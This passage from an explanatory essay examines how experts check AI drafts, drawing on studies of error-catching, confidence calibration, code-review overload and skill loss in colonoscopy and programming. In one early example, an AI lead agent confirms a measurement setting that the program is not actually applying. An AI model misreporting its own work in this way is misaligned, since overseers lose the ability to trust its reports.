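The scientist caught 57 errors and personally fixed one. Agents did nearly all the repairs, usually making the first edit within three or four minutes of the scientist's decision. In 146 cases, the only thing to correct was a mistaken belief, such as a misread result.

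The agents also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, most of which were slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a number that was off by a factor of ten.

The scientist tended to catch a different kind of error. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as close together as 0.01 millimeters, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw that the plotted points still lay on a grid 0.05 millimeters apart. The setting was right, but the program wasn't applying it, and a specialist agent corrected the code. The scientist also noticed that measurements had drifted toward the wrong structure, and that the analysis included orientations where the data had no valid peak.

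These counts don't measure what share of errors the team caught, because the table omits errors that nobody noticed. They also come from a single scientist, and the auditor's judgments are approximate. A human who checked samples of the auditor's reconstructed chains of events agreed with every step in 62% to 86% of the chains, depending on the sample. But the difference between 57 catches and one repair is too large for labeling mistakes to explain.

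### What to show

The scientist could catch the spacing error because the screen showed where the instrument had actually measured. If the screen had only confirmed the setting again, the error would have stayed hidden. An expert who can see the output in a familiar form, such as a map, a chart or a total, can often tell that something is wrong before knowing why.

#### Sources beside the claims

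Linking each claim to its source saves the expert from searching for the source. In g-AMIE's review screen, the full transcript of the interview sits to the left of the clinical note, so a physician can check a reported symptom against what the patient said. The designers first interviewed ten physicians, who asked for this. But all three groups in the trial used the same screen, so the results don't show how much the transcript helped.

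Source links also direct attention to what the draft contains. Vedadi and colleagues print an example of a g-AMIE note and point out that it never says the patient might need hospital care. A physician could match every line of that note to the transcript and still miss the omission. Source links therefore suit drafts whose main risk is a wrong or invented detail. To catch omissions, the expert needs a separate list of what the finished work should cover, preferably written before they see the draft.

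#### Assumptions first

If a draft begins with its inputs and assumptions, an expert can find a fundamental error before reading anything that depends on it. The draft about the woman with the cough could have begun: "Compared with the film from two years ago. A film from eight weeks ago is on file but was not used." A radiologist who read that would have known at once that the word "new" was unreliable. The X-ray agents' reports could also have started with the spacing they measured, and a research report with the settings of its experiment.

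A statement of assumptions is different from an explanation. Physicians who reviewed case analyses for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) strongly supported showing the reasoning behind each diagnosis. But an explanation that experts value may not help them spot a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate this loss of accuracy.

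Assumptions are a better opening for a draft than an explanation, because the radiologist can look up an assumption such as "compared with the film from two years ago," while an explanation gives reasons to believe the answer. This argument rests on how such errors arise, not on a trial. A hospital could test it by planting wrong comparisons in old reports, stating them at the top of half the drafts, and counting how many its radiologists catch in each half.

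#### Confidence, once somebody has tested it

A confidence label can help experts decide what to check first, but only if the model is right more often when it is more confident. The physics test allows a simple check, because the models labeled each tag as high, medium or low confidence. These are the shares that matched the experts' tags:

| Model's confidence | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
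| High | 41 of 93 (44%) | 14 of 57 (25%) |
| Medium | 15 of 89 (17%) | 4 of 46 (9%) |
| Low | 5 of 67 (7%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

GPT-5's labels were informative, but for Llama, a much smaller model, there was no real difference between medium and low. Even the tags GPT-5 labeled "high" matched the experts' less than half the time, which few experts would guess from the word. It would be more honest to show "44% of tags like this matched the experts'" on the screen. The figure has to come from similar work, since Ahuja found that one set of ratings could be somewhat useful for most tasks and almost useless for summaries.

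When a model's stated confidence is unreliable, checking which answers recur across repeated runs can sometimes replace it. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. The method takes 20 runs instead of one, and it can't remove a mistake that the model makes consistently. It could also discard a good recommendation that appears only occasionally, so it suits filtering out dangerous advice better than searching for a rare diagnosis.

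### Choosing an arrangement

| Features of the task | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Drafts are usually sound and quick to check | Model drafts, expert edits |
| Drafts are often faulty, or a missed error does serious harm | Expert answers first, and the model answers separately from the case alone |
| A person has to do the work anyway | Model criticizes the finished work |
| There are too many cases to check them all | Expert checks the model's flags, then searches some unflagged cases |
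| A trusted expert version already exists | Expert reviews the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements |
| Gathering facts takes most of the time, but a professional must decide | Model gathers facts and drafts, expert decides with the record beside the draft |
| The draft is weak, and the expert can say what is missing | Expert comments, model revises, expert checks the new version |
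| The draft is strong, with a few local errors | Expert corrects them by hand and leaves the rest alone |
| Drafts are less reliable than the break-even point | Expert works without a draft |

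## How workload and skill change over time

In a trial, experts who mostly learned their work without a model check a certain number of AI drafts. Both the number of drafts and the way experts learn their work can change once the system is in daily use.

Suppose a partner at a law firm checks 12 AI-drafted memos a week during a pilot and spends an hour on each. The pilot goes well, and lawyers start requesting memos they would never have had time to write. A year later, the partner receives 24 a week but has only 15 hours to check them, so the partner cuts the time per memo to 37.5 minutes to avoid a growing backlog. Assume that the AI's error rate and the partner's skill haven't changed, and that checking works like the exponential search in Lijo's model, with an error taking 20 minutes to find on average. The partner now misses 15% of errors instead of 5%, and with twice as many memos,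 about six times as many errors get through each week.

### More changes than reviewers can read

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company where the workload grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged per month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase, since the researchers' main estimate is that it raised the number by a factor of 1.46.

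The number of code changes at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who read everything would have had roughly 3.5 times as much code to read.

The next table applies the reported shares to every 100 changes the company used to make, assuming the shares and the growth cover the same months.

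| What a person did with the change | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers reviewed many of these, and their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

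The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers still catch errors, because developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Because the total number of changes grew, a steady share also means more reversals. The company would have learned more by planting errors and counting how many its human and automated reviewers caught.

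He and his colleagues advise companies to pair any output target with targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), however, quotes one company's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review of code.

### Where the extra output goes

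*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases.

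Their explanation is that each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If that output grows by a factor $A$ and the human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1 - \theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage gain from 1% more input, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $\theta$ were 0.5, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. After the first doubling, a team would gain far more from faster reviewing than from more code.

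However, the researchers did not measure reviewers' time. They infer the bottleneck from how the gains shrink, and they assume in their model that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it. Yet at the company in the previous study, about a third of changes had no human review. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team can put more into each release without releasing more often. The number of new apps in app stores has risen, but their total use in the first three months after launch has not, which is some further evidence that the extra code has had limited value so far.

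Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. The backlog mostly concerns experiments, so it isn't evidence that scientists have fallen behind on checking AI drafts. A longer list could even be useful if it lets them choose better hypotheses to test.

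According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), 46% of surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. These are self-reports from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users, and they don't show whether the checking works.

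### Losing a skill

Even an expert with enough time may become worse at checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centers that had introduced software to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

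If AI caused the fall, about one patient in 17 had adenomas that doctors missed but would previously have found. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients could have differed between the periods, or detection could have changed with the season or for some other reason. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall lasted.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The study counted procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

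| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first period to the last. This contradicts the Polish result less clearly than it seems to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary loss could have disappeared before or during the last period. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is also consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

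The Norwegian study was too small to rule out such a fall. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per experience group in each period, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The standard formula requires 1,376, so the plan was adequate only with the two groups combined. If a hospital compared 100 of one doctor's procedures before AI with 100 after, the measured change would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The hospital could detect a loss of skill across a department much sooner than in an individual.

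### Never acquiring it

A before-and-after comparison can't isolate AI's effect on the skill of a trainee who has used it from the beginning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors seem to have done slightly better at the end than at the start, but they had also gained more than a year of practice. Nobody can say whether they would have improved more without AI, because there was no group that trained without it.

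In a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant, running the older model GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

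The gap between the groups with and without AI was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to correct AI drafts. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Most participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so experienced programmers can also fail to learn something new when a model does the work.

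How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
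| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen differently. The trial also covered at most 35 minutes of work and tested people immediately afterward, so it can't show how much either group would have learned over months.

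Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles unaided, then with optional AI, then unaided again. Those who asked for AI did worse once it was removed, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while having learned very different amounts, and that AI-free contests help distinguish them.

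An employer who looks only at finished work could easily miss this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about the data companies and researchers collect on AI use, which mostly shows people using skills they already have. It also says current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, which seems right.

### When to test again

The intervals suggested here are judgments based on sample sizes, not the results of a trial. They assume a department whose experts correct 200 drafts a week.

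Each week, the department can log how many drafts arrive, how many are waiting, how long experts spend checking each one, and how many they sign unchanged. If checking times fall but the model hasn't improved, the experts are probably skimming.

Four planted errors a week is 2% of the drafts, few enough that experts shouldn't come to expect them. That adds up to about 50 a quarter, enough that a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% between two quarters would be statistically significant more often than not.

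The department should have its staff do one case in twenty, chosen at random, without AI. That gives about 130 cases a quarter, enough to measure the department's unaided accuracy to within about 8 percentage points, or 4 over a year. The department should set this share at the start, because people who are used to AI may later refuse to work without it. It should also supervise the unaided work, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of participants used AI although they had agreed not to or been told not to.

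Doing one case in twenty without AI may be enough to measure a skill but not to preserve it. The Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after AI was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. If unaided scores drop, the department could raise the share to one in five and see whether the scores recover. Trainees need more practice than this, and could work unaided until they reach the standard expected of someone who signs reports.

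The department should also keep its original unaided scores so that it can spot the false gain Rush warned about in METR's first trial. If experts' unaided accuracy fell from 70% to 60% while their accuracy with drafts stayed at 81%, the benefit of AI would appear to grow from 11 points to 21.

Whenever the model changes, the department needs to remeasure everything that depends on it. Before switching, it can run the new model on saved cases with known answers and measure checking time, repair time and the reliability of any confidence labels. It also needs new planted errors, because the new model may make different mistakes. Corrections that helped with the old model can do harm with a better one, as in the example of the invented law firm. Running the saved cases every month could also reveal unannounced updates by the supplier.

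The department should decide in advance which results would change the arrangement:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Drafts waiting for review increase for four weeks | Limit new drafts or add reviewers |
| Experts catch fewer planted errors | Give them more time, or have them answer first |
| Unaided accuracy stays below the agreed minimum despite extra practice | Stop using drafts until it recovers |
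| Missed errors cost more than the drafts save | Return to working without drafts |
| Corrections do at least as much harm as good, and the model's dangerous errors are rare enough to accept | Use the drafts uncorrected, where the law allows, and audit a random sample |

One bad quarter usually shouldn't end an arrangement. If each quarterly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 34%, so it makes sense to repeat the test before ending it. But after a dangerous error, the department should suspend the drafts while it investigates.

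Handing a task to the model requires stronger evidence than taking it back. If about 300 uncorrected drafts contained no dangerous errors, the rate of such errors would be below 1% with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for charts, which Epoch AI has already partly automated, but not for X-rays. Handing over a task also becomes harder to reverse with time, because experts who no longer do or correct the work may lose the skill to resume it.
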